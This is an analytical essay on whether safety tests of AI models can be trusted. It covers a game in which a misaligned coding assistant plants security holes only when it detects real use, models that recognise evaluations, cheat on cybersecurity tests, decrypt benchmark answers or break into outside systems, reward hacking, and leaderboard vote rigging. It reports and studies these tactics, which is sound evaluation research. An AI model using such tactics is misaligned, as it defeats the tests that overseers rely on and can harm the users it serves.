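Another reply is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, so that a model can't misbehave in real use without risking doing so in a test. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this with a simple game. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if the tests reveal no security holes in its code. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that its goal is to write code with such holes.

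If a misaligned assistant wrote a security hole at random 1% of the time, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if it can recognise tests, it can write secure code in all of them and is certain to pass. The company then can't infer anything about the assistant's aims from a clean result.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't tell tests from real use, gains nothing from writing secure code, and has no memory of earlier tasks. It has to choose one probability *p* of writing a hole, which applies everywhere. The average number of holes it gets into real use is

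10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and writes about ten holes if it does.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that occasionally sees a sign that it is in real use. In their game, if the sign never appears in tests but appears in at least one real use in 1,001, the assistant's best strategy is to write a hole only when it sees the sign. It then passes every test, so running a million tests instead of 1,000 wouldn't catch it.

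| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Average holes in real use | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a hole 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004 | 0.004% |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 3.7 | 27% |
| Recognises one real use in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 50% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The averages count an assistant that fails as causing no holes.

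The tester needs tests that are indistinguishable from real use to within some small δ. This means that, for every method the model could use to guess whether it is in real use, the rate of guessing "real" differs by at most δ between tests and real use. If a model misbehaves only when it guesses "real", and never makes that guess during a test, it can misbehave in at most a share δ of real uses. To keep the expected number of such cases to at most one, δ must be at most 0.01% for a model with 10,000 uses, and at most one in a billion for a model with a billion uses.

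Cryptographers use almost the same definition for codes, but they can often show that telling two things apart would require solving a hard problem. No one has shown anything similar for AI tests, which may differ from real use in length, style or a single implausible detail.

If testers met this standard, an assistant in the game that values writing secure code even 1% as much as writing a hole would do best by never writing holes, because it would lose all 10,000 uses if one were discovered. An assistant that dislikes secure code as much as it likes holes would write a hole about half the time, and the tests would be practically certain to catch it. However, testers can only react to harm they recognise. When Kovařík and colleagues also let the assistant do damage that looks like an honest mistake, a misaligned assistant never has a reason to behave well.

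### Building tests from real conversations

OpenAI researchers have come closest to meeting this standard for ordinary chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks those replies for misbehaviour.

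To see how realistic this is, researchers gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about who was overseeing or scoring it.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
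| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 29.06% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, so recognising the traditional tests required no difficult computation. For the simulated conversations, the rates differ by only 0.26 percentage points, but that result is for a single method of guessing, and the definition covers every method the model could use. An average can also hide a rare sign that reveals real use.

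The simulations also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software.

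Rare misbehaviour is harder to measure. If 100,000 simulated replies contain no example of it, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Ordinary conversations also seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so the tester has to invent such situations, which makes the test easier for the model to recognise.

Agents that use tools pose a further difficulty, because a tester can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past responses, a judge comparing an imitated run with a real run chose the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

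OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers generally can't use this method with recent data, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The developer, which has a commercial interest in the result, can therefore run a more realistic test than outside testers.

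The tester could also make real use look more like a test. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes this as a defence against a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it. In the game above, this would remove the sign that the assistant waits for. Ivanov, who reports building alignment tests that models couldn't distinguish from real data, also considers it acceptable if models suspect a test during real use.

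But a model that doubts whether its surroundings are real may also take less care. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model can wrongly conclude that the people its actions affect are simulated, and give invalid reasons. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

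### How models behave when they suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because the suspicion wouldn't help it do so if it arose just as often in real conversations.

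Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that it rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to nearly American levels within a few months. Models also don't always mention this awareness in what they write. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

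Testers need to know whether this awareness changes behaviour, which Anthropic has investigated with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large these effects were, or whether they made the model look safer.

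Hobbhahn reports experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added to it. A safety test that the model recognises would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

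In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct objective substantially changed their success rate, and telling them a false objective changed it in the opposite direction. Someone lying on a complex questionnaire similarly needs to know which profile the tester wants.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems to conflict with this result but is compatible with it. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, the experiment added one line to the instructions, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are compatible because the added line also hinted at the objective by saying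 what the benchmark measured. Peralice calls the findings very tentative and tested the line in only one environment.

### Going after the score

A model can also ignore the task and look for the answers or the scoring program. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Encrypting the answers mainly keeps them out of ordinary search results. It isn't a hardness barrier, because anyone who runs a test of this kind must be able to decrypt them.

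Every model that AISI checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. An automated monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions and may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, because they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time.

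Harder tasks may even encourage such behaviour, because a model gains most from a shortcut when solving the task honestly is slow or impossible. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to reach the institute's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. One incident can't establish a pattern.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines the incident. Harder questions couldn't have prevented the break-in, because only ordinary computer security keeps an agent from reaching systems outside its test.

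The newest models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The peralice post also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on its benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, which had the next-lowest rate. But one line about measuring behaviour sharply lowered Fable 5.2's rate, so a low rate in tests may partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested.

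An agent can also raise its score without breaking any rule, by neglecting whatever the test doesn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that this happens under general assumptions. They use a model from the economics of employment contracts, in which an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality and the test covers only some of them.

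Suppose a report should be clear and accurate, and the two matter equally, but the test measures only clarity. The value of each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that fully shares the tester's aims spends half its effort on each. If an agent instead gives equal weight to the score and the tester's aims, it values accuracy half as much as clarity. It then spends 80% of its effort on clarity and 20% on accuracy, and the report's total value falls by about 5%.

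The neglect may get worse when agents use many tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds something to check, ten tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and a hundred give at least 5,050. A tester who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but their proof assumes that the score has some influence on the agent beyond that of the aims the agent shares with the tester. Without that influence, the distortion would disappear. The proof doesn't depend on computing power, so hardness can't change its conclusion.

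### Rankings decided by votes

Some leaderboards rank models by popular vote. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site combines the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage is real. The part due to luck would disappear if the operator ranked the chosen version only by new votes.

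Voters can also cheat. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) put the number at roughly a thousand. The square-root rule for close elections gives a similar figure, since the square root of 1.7 million is about 1,300.

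Hiding the models' names was supposed to prevent dishonest voting, but Huang and colleagues could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. Finding the best false ballot under single transferable vote (STV) can be NP-hard, but a dishonest voter here only has to choose between two answers and can return to vote again.

The operators responded with rules and ordinary security. In April 2025, the site updated its policies and added the released version of Llama 4, after Meta had entered a different, experimental version. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences against false votes. The site already limited how fast people could vote and screened for bots and malicious users, and the developers began to add logins and further checks that a voter is human. These measures make each false vote more expensive, but a company may still pay for a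 thousand of them if it expects a higher rank to bring in customers.
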